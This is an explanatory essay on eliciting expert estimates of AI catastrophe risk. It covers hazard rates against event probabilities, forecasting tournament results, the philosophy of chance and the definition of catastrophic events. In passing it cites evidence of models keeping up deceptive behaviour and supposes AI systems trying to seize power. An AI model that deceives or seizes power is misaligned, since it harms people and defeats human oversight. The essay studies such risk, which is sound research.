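# Asking experts for hazard rates instead of event probabilities when estimating rare AI catastrophes

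## Two ways to ask an expert about a rare catastrophe

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for numerical judgements about things that nobody can yet measure. Engineers have used it for reactor accidents and geologists for volcanic eruptions. In recent years, several research groups have applied it to the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so any numerical estimate of this risk has to rely on judgement.

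Nearly all published estimates give the probability that the catastrophe will happen by some date. People in the AI industry call this a "p(doom)". In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the probability that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Within days, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data supported figures of this kind. An expert could instead estimate how fast the risk builds up per year and how sure they are of that rate. The probability for any date can then be calculated. It is unclear whether asking for a rate gets better answers or only more orderly ones.

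### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate trial of the direct question is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to forecast well, ran from June to October 2022. Williams counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) and 80 were experts. Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and let everyone argue and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

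The organisers couldn't reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer the prediction came. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, a catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant AI wiping out humanity or cutting the population to below 5,000.

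The median AI expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and months of argument did not resolve the disagreement. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could be paid for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions whose answers would not embarrass them any time soon. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried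 about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the medians are dated. The closest current figures come from the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe with the same 10% threshold. These answers are conditional on scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030; in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

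| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

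Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the 2022 experts gave unconditionally. The two panels consist of different people, so this does not show that experts have become less worried. The newer panel also raised its expectations of how much AI will change society by 2040 over the nine months to May 2026. Some other recent estimates do not belong in the table, such as those from the 272 experts in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), who counted as few as a million deaths as a catastrophe.

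### Rates, horizons and the formula that joins them

Each cell of that table gives an *event probability*, the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once before a stated date. The *horizon* is the length of time the event probability covers, about eight years for the tournament's 2030 column and 78 for its 2100 column. The *hazard rate*, or simply the rate, is the expected number of events per period, usually a year, given that none has happened yet. A small rate nearly equals the probability of an event in that period. At a rate of 1% a year, the probability of an event within the year is 0.995%.

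Suppose that somebody knows the rate and that it never changes. Call it λ, and let T be the horizon in years. Cut the horizon into a large number n of equal slices. The probability of an event in one slice is about λT/n, so the probability of getting through the slice without one is about 1 − λT/n. If what happens in one slice has no influence on the next, the probability of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get thinner this product approaches exp(−λT). The event probability is what is left over:

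P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

At a rate of 1% a year, the probability of at least one event is 9.5% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. Multiplying the rate by the number of years gives 10% and 100%, which is close enough for most purposes over ten years but badly wrong over a hundred. Multiplication gives the average number of events. An average of one per century can include centuries with two or three events and others with none.

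The formula can also convert an event probability into a rate. A probability P over T years corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(1 − P)/T, so "more than 10% within the next decade" amounts to a little over 1% a year. Counting from the end of 2022, the AI experts' three median probabilities of catastrophe in the tournament imply an average rate of about 0.04% a year up to 2030, 0.24% a year from then to 2050, and 0.15% a year for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' medians imply much lower rates for the same periods, about 0.001%, 0.036% and 0.028%, but these also rise and then fall. No constant rate fits either group's medians. Perhaps no single participant held exactly this view, since these are group medians. But a changing rate is sensible if the dangerous systems are still some years off, so anyone who assumes a constant rate has to argue for it.

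### Asking about the rate itself

Alternatively, one can ask the expert what the yearly rate of this catastrophe might be and how sure they are. The expert could reply that the rate is as likely as not to be above 0.1% a year, with a one in ten chance that it is above 1% and a one in ten chance that it is below 0.01%. This reply gives a distribution over the rate. It shows separately how dangerous the expert thinks the situation is and how much they claim to know about it, whereas a single probability such as "5% by 2050" combines the two.

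One reason to ask for a hazard rate is the hope that a single answer will cover every time horizon. Experts asked directly for event probabilities must give a separate answer for each date, and those answers can be inconsistent. For example, the probability can't be 5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, and most inconsistencies are harder to spot than that. A distribution over the hazard rate, combined with an assumption about how the rate changes over time, gives a probability for every date.

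Some existing forecasts already come close to this. The 2026 panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and 25% by 2031. Multiplying these gives overall probabilities of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. A constant rate of 4% a year from the middle of 2026 gives 62% by the end of 2050, 32% by 2035 and 20% by 2031, so a single rate roughly reproduces all three forecasts. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because an expert who starts from a rate ten times too high will give probabilities that are too high for every date.

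The other hope is that assigning probabilities to candidate rates commits an expert in advance to how their answer should change with new evidence, which a single forecast such as "12% by 2100" does not. Each candidate rate implies a probability for whatever happens next. If the rate is 10% a year, a decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 37%, and if it is 0.1% a year, the probability is 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe should therefore cut the expert's odds on the higher rate, relative to the lower, to a little over a third of what they were.

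The commitment is real but weak at the rates under discussion. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 90% if the rate is 1% a year and 99% if it is 0.1%, so observing one barely helps distinguish the two rates. Because this evidence accumulates slowly, most of the learning would have to come from lesser events.

### Whether any such number is fit for policy

A more basic objection applies to both questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two Princeton researchers, argues that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of where it came from. Forecasters can't base the probability on past cases, because none is similar enough to losing control of a superhuman AI. Astronomers can use a model to estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts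 and can relate size to frequency, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. According to the essay, those two points differ by a factor of at least 100.

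The essay argues that a track record could not show whom to believe. In its thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

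That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and recalculating with otherwise identical assumptions gives about a hundred thousand questions. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. That would be a large research programme but not an unreasonable one. It would still not resolve the essay's other doubt, about whether skill at forecasting rare events in general carries over to an event unlike any of them.

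An expert who lacks the evidence to estimate a probability also lacks the evidence to estimate a rate. People's answers about tiny risks are also fragile. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a public survey by the tournament's organisers in which a change of wording moved the median by orders of magnitude. Even plentiful data on small events does not settle the rate of huge ones. titotal takes a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to the whole human race. This gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorism causes extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation assumes it holds over seven more.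 A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low risk figures because of their general record. But it doesn't show that the high figures are right, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate significantly with their views of long-term risk.

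Debate has not settled experts' disagreements much better than scoring their forecasts has. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried forecasters put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers looked for questions that would be resolved soon and whose answers would narrow the gap. One of the best they found was expected to close about 5% of it.

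Most of the present evidence therefore supports the objection, at least against anyone who offers a single figure as a finding. Evidence that could weaken it would come from a different exercise than the tournament, in which experts state yearly rates now for several kinds of lesser AI incident that happen often enough to count within a few years. If the counts roughly match those rates, there is some reason to listen to the same experts about somewhat larger incidents, but very little if the rates are off by a factor of a hundred. The last step, from incidents people can count to a catastrophe nobody has seen, would still rest on judgement, and titotal's terrorism calculation fails at that step.

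## What the distribution is about: chance and subjective probability

An expert who puts a probability of one in ten on the rate being above 1% a year appears to be stating the probability of a probability. Statisticians have argued for most of a century about whether such a statement means anything. A coin is the simplest example of what it could mean.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin may be bent. Its bias, the chance that a toss lands heads, depends on the metal and on the way people toss it, and it has some value whether or not anybody knows it. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, gives the example of a person who is 27% sure that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% sure that it is 35% and 51% sure that it is 80%. This person's probability that the next toss lands heads should be

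0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

which is the mean of their distribution over the bias. The person is certain that the bias is not 62%, since 62% is not among the values they think possible, and yet 62% is the right probability for them to bet with. The bias is a fact about the coin. The 62% reflects what this person knows, and somebody who had watched more tosses would have a different figure for the same coin.

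Lewis was a philosopher who took probability to be degree of belief but thought that science needed objective chances as well. He called the rule connecting them the Principal Principle. Let A be a proposition such as "the coin lands heads", let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be whatever else the person knows. Then

C(A | X and E) = x

where C stands for any reasonable set of starting beliefs. In words, anyone who knows the chance should adopt it as their probability. The principle holds only if E is "admissible", which roughly means that it bears on the outcome only by way of the chance. A record of 86 heads in 100 tosses is admissible. Somebody who stays convinced that the coin is fair in spite of that record should still give heads 50%, although they are probably wrong to stay convinced. A reliable witness who saw the coin land provides inadmissible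 evidence, and a person who hears from the witness should stop relying on the chance.

A distribution over the bias also answers an old complaint about single probabilities, which is that they don't show how much a person knows. Hosni (2012), in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, discusses a person who has used their own coin for years without any sign of unfairness and knows nothing about a stranger's coin. They would give heads 50% for either coin. Hosni replies that if the difference matters, it belongs in the description of the problem. One way to include it is to give the familiar coin a narrow distribution around 50% and the stranger's coin a wide one. The two distributions lead to the same bet on the next toss. If each coin then landed heads five times in a row, the person would hardly change their mind about their own coin. But if they had started out thinking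 every bias equally likely for the stranger's coin, their probability of another head from it would rise to 86%.

### Why the mean and not the median

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reaches the same rule from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. He treats a probability as a description of what someone knows about an event. In his account, the person can be unsure of a "definitive number", the number they would assign as the probability if they knew it, rather than of the probability itself. Examples include the bias of the coin and the failure rate of a type of nuclear plant.

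Howard shows that consistency requires the probability of a single occurrence to be the mean of the distribution over the definitive number, not the median that people sometimes suggest. In an invented example, an engineer is 90% sure that each plant of a certain design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and 10% sure that the chance is 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the median. Extreme values cannot move the median much, which makes it attractive but also unsuitable here. If the worse possibility were a 1 in 2 chance of failure, the median would still be 1 in 10,000, but the engineer's probability of a failure would have to be about 5%.

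Suppose that one of these plants fails. The failure was a hundred times more likely under the worse number, so the engineer's probability for the worse number goes from 10% to 92%, and their probability that a second plant fails in a given year goes from 0.11% to 0.92%. The second probability rises because the first failure is evidence about the design the plants share, even though it did not damage the second plant. In Howard's own nuclear example, too, a failure in a group of plants thought very safe can greatly raise the probability of another. Similarly, unless a person is certain that a coin is fair, seeing a head must raise their probability of heads on the next toss.

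For rare catastrophes, the gap between the mean and median rates can be large. The expert whose median rate was 0.1% a year put a tenth of the probability above 1% and a tenth below 0.01%. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 0.5% a year, five times the median. More than a fifth of that mean comes from rates above 10% a year, although the expert gives such rates a probability of only about half a percent. An expert who answers the direct question by converting a typical rate into a probability will leave out most of the contribution from high rates. An expert who gives a distribution has to defend its upper end, which is uncomfortable, but others can at least see it.

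The mean is enough for one plant and one year. To find the probability that two plants both fail, the engineer needs the average of the squared chance, and Howard shows that with n plants the answer depends on the averages of all powers up to the nth. A mean of 0.11% is therefore not enough to work out the probability of a second failure. A global catastrophe may make a second one impossible, but the same problem arises with years without a catastrophe. If p is the unknown yearly chance, the probability of getting through n years is the average of (1 − p)^n, which depends on the shape of the whole distribution.

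### De Finetti's objection and his theorem

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, thought it was confused to speak of unknown probabilities. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which can be measured by betting. *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter by Gillies, describes the procedure. A person names a number q for some event. An experimenter then chooses a stake S, positive or negative, and the person pays q times S in exchange for S if the event happens. Because the person does not know which side of the bet they will get, they have a reason to name the number they actually believe. Their numbers are coherent if no combination of stakes would guarantee them a loss, which is true exactly when the numbers satisfy the rules of probability.

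On this account, a person can be unsure how the coin will land, but there is no true probability of heads for them to be unsure about. De Finetti wrote in capitals in the preface to his treatise that probability does not exist, meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds. He also thought all uncertainty was the same in kind. In a passage that appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he treats an unforeseeable future the same way as a forgotten past or a calculation that nobody has bothered to do. On this view, some opinions can still be better than others. Gillies tells how de Finetti had his students name betting numbers for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

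But engineers estimate unknown failure rates all the time, and their estimates are useful. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, explained how this could be so without any unknown probabilities. The person only has to judge that the order of outcomes is irrelevant. If they think that heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads, and likewise for every rearrangement of every longer sequence, their beliefs are *exchangeable*. De Finetti proved that if beliefs about an unlimited series of tosses are exchangeable, then the probability of any particular sequence with k heads in n tosses has the form

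∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(θ) dθ

Someone would use this formula if they believed there was a fixed but unknown bias θ and spread their belief over its possible values according to f.

The idea of the proof is to imagine a very large number N of tosses, of which K land heads. Since order is irrelevant, every arrangement of those K heads is equally probable, so the first few tosses behave like draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them marked "heads". The person does not know K, so their beliefs are an average over urns with different proportions of marked balls. When the urn is huge, removing a few balls hardly changes the proportion that remains, so drawing from it is almost the same as tossing a coin with bias K/N. As N grows without limit, the average over urns becomes an average over biases.

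Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability* credits exchangeability with filling the gap between frequency and degree of belief, and de Finetti's theorem removes much of the philosophical difficulty from the elicitation. An expert who shares de Finetti's doubts can still give a distribution over a rate, because they need only judge that the periods in question are interchangeable, without believing that such a rate exists in nature. That judgement is substantial, and doubtful for AI, but it concerns periods and systems that experts can discuss.

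### When doubt about a probability matters

People can be unsure of a probability for two reasons, and Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about probability*, argue that only one of them fits the subjective theory. Sometimes the probability depends on other events that the person does not yet know about, and they can be unsure of it while remaining consistent. Other times they cannot make their opinion any more exact, which Mosleh and Bier call cognitive imprecision. This imprecision appears to conflict with the theory's axioms as they stand, which assume that a person can settle on a precise number.

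Heckerman and Jimison (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Confidence*, use an example from de Finetti of a probability that depends on other events. A man cannot decide how likely his football team is to win, because the result depends on whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players get a promised bonus. He can give a probability for each combination, from 40% if everything goes badly to 70% if everything goes well. Weighting these by how likely the combinations are gives 53%. Heckerman and Jimison think he would have been unlikely to say 53% if asked directly, and would have said 40%, 50% or 60% instead.

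An elicitor can use the same procedure for a hazard rate by asking the expert what they would have to learn to raise their estimate from 0.1% a year to 1%. If the expert can answer (for example, that a certain method of controlling AI systems fails on more capable ones), the width of their distribution reflects uncertainty about something they could in principle learn. An expert who has no idea what would change their estimate is probably reporting imprecision, and their wide distribution should not count as a considered view that the rate could be very high.

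Uncertainty about a probability often makes no difference to a decision. The football fan can win or lose $5,000. With a 53% chance of winning, the bet is worth $300 to him on average, whether or not he is certain of the 53%. The uncertainty matters if he can wait until just before the match to decide. He would then learn the three facts and could decline to bet in the worst case, where he would lose $1,000 on average. That case has a probability of 14%, so waiting is worth about $140. Howard adds that learning the definitive number can never be worth more than learning whether the event itself will happen.

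According to Mosleh and Bier, uncertainty about a probability can matter to a decision whenever the expected value of what the decision-maker cares about is nonlinear in that probability. The value of a single bet is linear, since doubling the probability of winning doubles the expected winnings, so only the mean probability matters. The probability that two plants both fail is the square of the probability that one does, so the spread of the distribution matters too. The spread also matters when anything is operated for decades. A regulator who had to approve an AI system for one year, with no chance to learn anything first, could use a direct answer to "how probable is a catastrophe this year?" and would gain nothing from a distribution over the rate with the same mean. The distribution becomes worth eliciting when the approval runs for many years, or when the regulator can review it.

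### What the chance of an AI catastrophe could be

The unknown quantity that the distribution describes is less obvious for a global catastrophe than for a coin. An expert asked about a catastrophe that has never happened, and may be able to happen only once, could have in mind a physical propensity, a frequency or a parameter in a model, and it matters which one they mean.

A physical propensity would be the world's current tendency to produce the catastrophe, much as a tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year. Lewis thinks that such chances belong to single cases, whether or not there are similar ones, so the catastrophe could have one even though it is unique. In *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)*, the physicist D'Agostini (2016) assigns probabilities to propensities in data analysis. AI systems may have some tendencies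 that researchers can measure. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but he notes that experts still do not know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond.

This reading comes closest to what people probably mean when they ask how dangerous AI is, but the propensity may be close to 0 or 1. Suppose the AI systems of 2035 either would or would not try to seize power given the opportunity, and would succeed if they tried. The chance of catastrophe is then near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. An expert's 5% would almost entirely describe the expert's uncertainty about which case holds, and asking for a distribution over the propensity would produce two spikes. Even for coins, the claim that a chance lies strictly between 0 and 1 needs some argument. Lewis defends his coin example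 by noting that air resistance depends on random events in chemical bonds, and offers radioactive decay as an alternative for readers who are not convinced.

Propensities also change over time. In an example from Lewis, someone enters a labyrinth at eleven, chooses turns by tossing coins, and has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance falls to 26% after some bad turns, rises to 78% after some good ones, and is 100% once they arrive. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 likewise changes, so experts have a fixed value to estimate only if the question states the date at which the chance applies. A yearly rate is somewhat easier to interpret because it applies to one year at a time, but the rate in 2040 will depend on what people have built by then.

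A frequency would be easier to check, because engineers can count how many valves fail in a large population and count more if they disagree. Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, recommends frequency methods for things like valves and subjective probabilities for terrorist attacks, which analysts do not regard as repetitions of the same event. AI catastrophes are like terrorist attacks in this respect, and there is no natural population in which to count them. One catastrophe per thousand calendar years is a different rate from one per thousand advanced AI systems, and if the rate per system stays constant, the rate per year rises as companies deploy more systems. More generally, *From Chance to Credence* points out that one can't assume every chancy event has many duplicates.

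Experts sometimes try to get around the lack of a frequency by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and asking in how many of them the catastrophe happens. This can help people think about small numbers, but it does not supply the missing frequency. Lewis objects that there is no single sequence of results that would occur if somebody repeated a toss forever, since many sequences might occur, each with its own frequency. An expert who imagines a thousand worlds still has to decide in how many the catastrophe happens, without any help from having imagined them. The frequency interpretation works much better for lesser AI incidents, which do recur.

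The remaining option is to treat the rate as a parameter in a model, such as the λ in 1 − exp(−λT) or its counterpart in a more complicated calculation. The expert then claims only that reasoning with such a rate is a good way to organise their beliefs, not that the rate exists in the world. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI risk estimates to come from models that set out each step from a source of danger to the harm, with a likelihood for each step. A rate from such a model comes with reasons that other people can challenge.

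De Finetti's theorem, however, supports this reading only indirectly, because it applies to events that can recur without limit. If at most one catastrophe can happen, and it is equally likely to happen in any year of an endless series, the probability for each year must be zero, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than one. To use the theorem, the expert has to imagine an endless series of runs of the same year, each starting from a world that is still intact. They also have to consider the runs interchangeable. An expert who expects AI in 2036 to be very different from AI in 2026 will not consider the actual years between them interchangeable.

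A model can also be wrong, and then its parameter is not a definitive number in Howard's sense. Somebody who learned that λ was 0.1% in a model they distrusted would have no reason to adopt 0.1% as their probability. The elicitation has to account for the expert's doubts about the model, either with a wider distribution over λ or with a second model. An elicitor who mentions neither will get answers that are too confident.

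Howard's definition also doesn't rule out full knowledge of the future, which would be definitive and give a value of 0 or 1. Heckerman and Jimison suggest a practical limit. In their method, the unknown quantity is the probability a person would assign after a specified investigation, and when the probability is needed for a decision, only investigations that could finish before the decision count. An elicitor could therefore ask for a distribution over the yearly rate the expert would settle on after, say, five more years of safety research and incident reports. The parameter reading with a limit of this kind seems best to me, because it requires neither a hidden propensity nor a population of catastrophes.

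### What compounds over the years

Risk analysts call randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty. Lohn uses a six-sided die to show how the two mix. Somebody has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The throw is random, while the hidden faces are fixed and the person doesn't know what is on them. Suppose they give each hidden face a one in three probability of having a star, independently of the others. Their probability of a star on the next throw is then also one in three. If every throw were an independent one in three risk, the probability of ten throws without a star would be 1.7%. Their probability is 5.6%, because the die may have only one star, which would make a long run of blanks more likely.

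Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk, and so wants experts to report measures of belief and plausibility as well as probability. Touzet and colleagues also find the uncertainty largely epistemic. They point to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the systems, and a training process that leaves even developers without a blueprint of what they have made. If that is right, compounding an expert's one-year probability of 5% over ten years may be a large mistake. The table gives three beliefs about an AI system that all imply a 5% probability for the first year.

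| Belief about the system | Catastrophe in year 1 | Within 10 years | In year 11, after 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% risk, independent each year | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Even odds of a 10% yearly risk or none | 5% | 33% | 2.6% |
| A 5% probability of a flaw that is fatal in year 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The direct question about one year cannot distinguish these beliefs. A direct question about ten years would, as would a distribution over the rate, provided that the expert also says whether the rate is fixed. A constant yearly rate is the wrong model for the flaw that is fatal at once, because the system either has the flaw or doesn't, and running it for longer does not make the flaw more likely to exist.

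Sorting uncertainty into randomness and ignorance is not quite enough to tell whether a risk compounds, and it can mislead. A fully deterministic AI system might do something disastrous in response to one request in a million, when nobody knows which requests those are. The system has no randomness, but every new request carries a new risk, and the risks compound. Conversely, a random accident during training might give a system a dangerous goal. That accident happened once, so its probability does not grow with each year that the system runs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that machine-learning researchers have used this pair of terms incoherently, for more quantities than two words can distinguish.

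The important question is whether each year brings a new trial whose result is independent of earlier results, given the rate. Risks from new requests, new users and newly trained systems may roughly fit this description. Doubts about whether a widely used safety method works at all do not, because the answer is the same for every year and every system that relies on the method. Most experts presumably have both in mind, and an elicitor can ask about them separately.

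Even when experts are uncertain about a fixed fact, quiet years do not always resolve the uncertainty. In the table, the flaw would become apparent in the first year, so one quiet year rules it out. But a system might behave well until it has enough power to do otherwise. If an expert gives such a flaw a probability of 5%, that probability should still be 5% after ten quiet years in which the system never had the opportunity to misbehave.

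## Defining the event, the period and how the rate may change

Before asking an expert for a rate, the elicitor has to define the event, the period and the conditions. Two experts who have different events in mind can give rates a hundred times apart without disagreeing about AI. The elicitor also has to ask whether the expert expects the rate to change over time, because that can affect a long-range probability more than the rate the expert gives.

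### The event

Thresholds for an AI catastrophe range from 50 deaths to human extinction. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes these as risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The 2022 tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is roughly 800 million deaths.

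An answer at one threshold is a poor guide to the answer at another. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of the same tournament, compares specialists in biological risk with superforecasters. The specialists expected more bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, but fewer with at least 100,000. They also gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, 3% against 0.8%. That question differs in more than size, since an engineered pathogen can escape from a laboratory by accident. An elicitor should therefore ask about the size of event that matters for the decision, and ask separately about any smaller events used as a check.

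A yearly rate also requires a date for the event. An epidemic might start in November 2028 and kill its 100,000th victim in March 2029. Dating the epidemic from the pathogen's release ties it to the AI systems in use at the time, which is useful if the rate is supposed to depend on those systems.

"Caused by AI" is harder to define than a number of deaths. Suppose terrorists release a pathogen after asking a chatbot for help with the laboratory work. The chatbot may have been indispensable, or it may have saved them a week. Under a strict definition, the attack counts only if it would not have happened without AI, so researchers must judge what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Under a loose definition, every attack to which AI contributed counts. As AI spreads into ordinary work, it will contribute to nearly everything, and the rate under the loose definition will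 rise even if the world becomes no more dangerous. Records don't help much. Jackson and colleagues point out that the public lists of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. They also expect attacks without advanced AI to become hard to find, which would leave researchers with no baseline.

One solution is to define the event without mentioning AI. The elicitor asks for the rate of the harm from any human cause, asks again assuming that AI has gained some capability, and treats the difference as AI's contribution. This works for pandemics and cyberattacks, which people can cause without AI, but not for a takeover by AI systems, which can't happen without it. There would be less doubt about the cause of a takeover, though.

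Finally, somebody has to judge whether the event has happened. For events that leave a functioning society, the definition can name a panel, a deadline and a rule for unclear cases. If experts argue for years about whether an outbreak came from a laboratory, for example, the panel could record a probability instead of a verdict. No panel could judge an extinction afterward, but asking what evidence a judge would need is still useful because it often reveals that two experts have different events in mind.

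### The period and the condition

A year is a convenient period, but a plain rate for 2035 averages over possible futures in which AI capabilities differ widely. A *conditional rate* is the expected number of catastrophes per year, given that systems of a stated capability are in use.

The closest published example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) might help people make biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under thirteen scenarios of LLM capabilities and with various safeguards.

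| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| LLMs match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards and the law requires screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

Probabilities this small for a single year are practically equal to hazard rates. The medians suggest that LLMs as good as the virologists would multiply the risk by five, and that the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the influenza scenario. The participants gave single probabilities rather than distributions over the rate, so the results don't show how sure each participant was.

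The study also shows that experts may read more into a condition than it states. Most participants expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An expert who gave the median answers should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless they had taken the condition to mean more than a test score. They may well have, because the test score raised the median slightly more than the scenario in which half of non-experts could actually make influenza virus. The gap may be noise, but if anything one would expect the real ability to be more alarming than the test. Perhaps the experts took a high score by early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought.

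Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey with a condition closer to the real danger. Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. Among those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use mid-2025 LLMs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before seeing these results, 77 forecasters put the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The definition covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and required either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

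The virology test result was already public by then, but the median was far from 1.5%. This suggests that the usefulness of a conditional rate depends on how closely the condition is linked to the harm. It doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because the two surveys had different samples. A test score is easy to check but several steps away from an epidemic. A trial with novices is slower and more expensive, but it is better evidence of what attackers could do.

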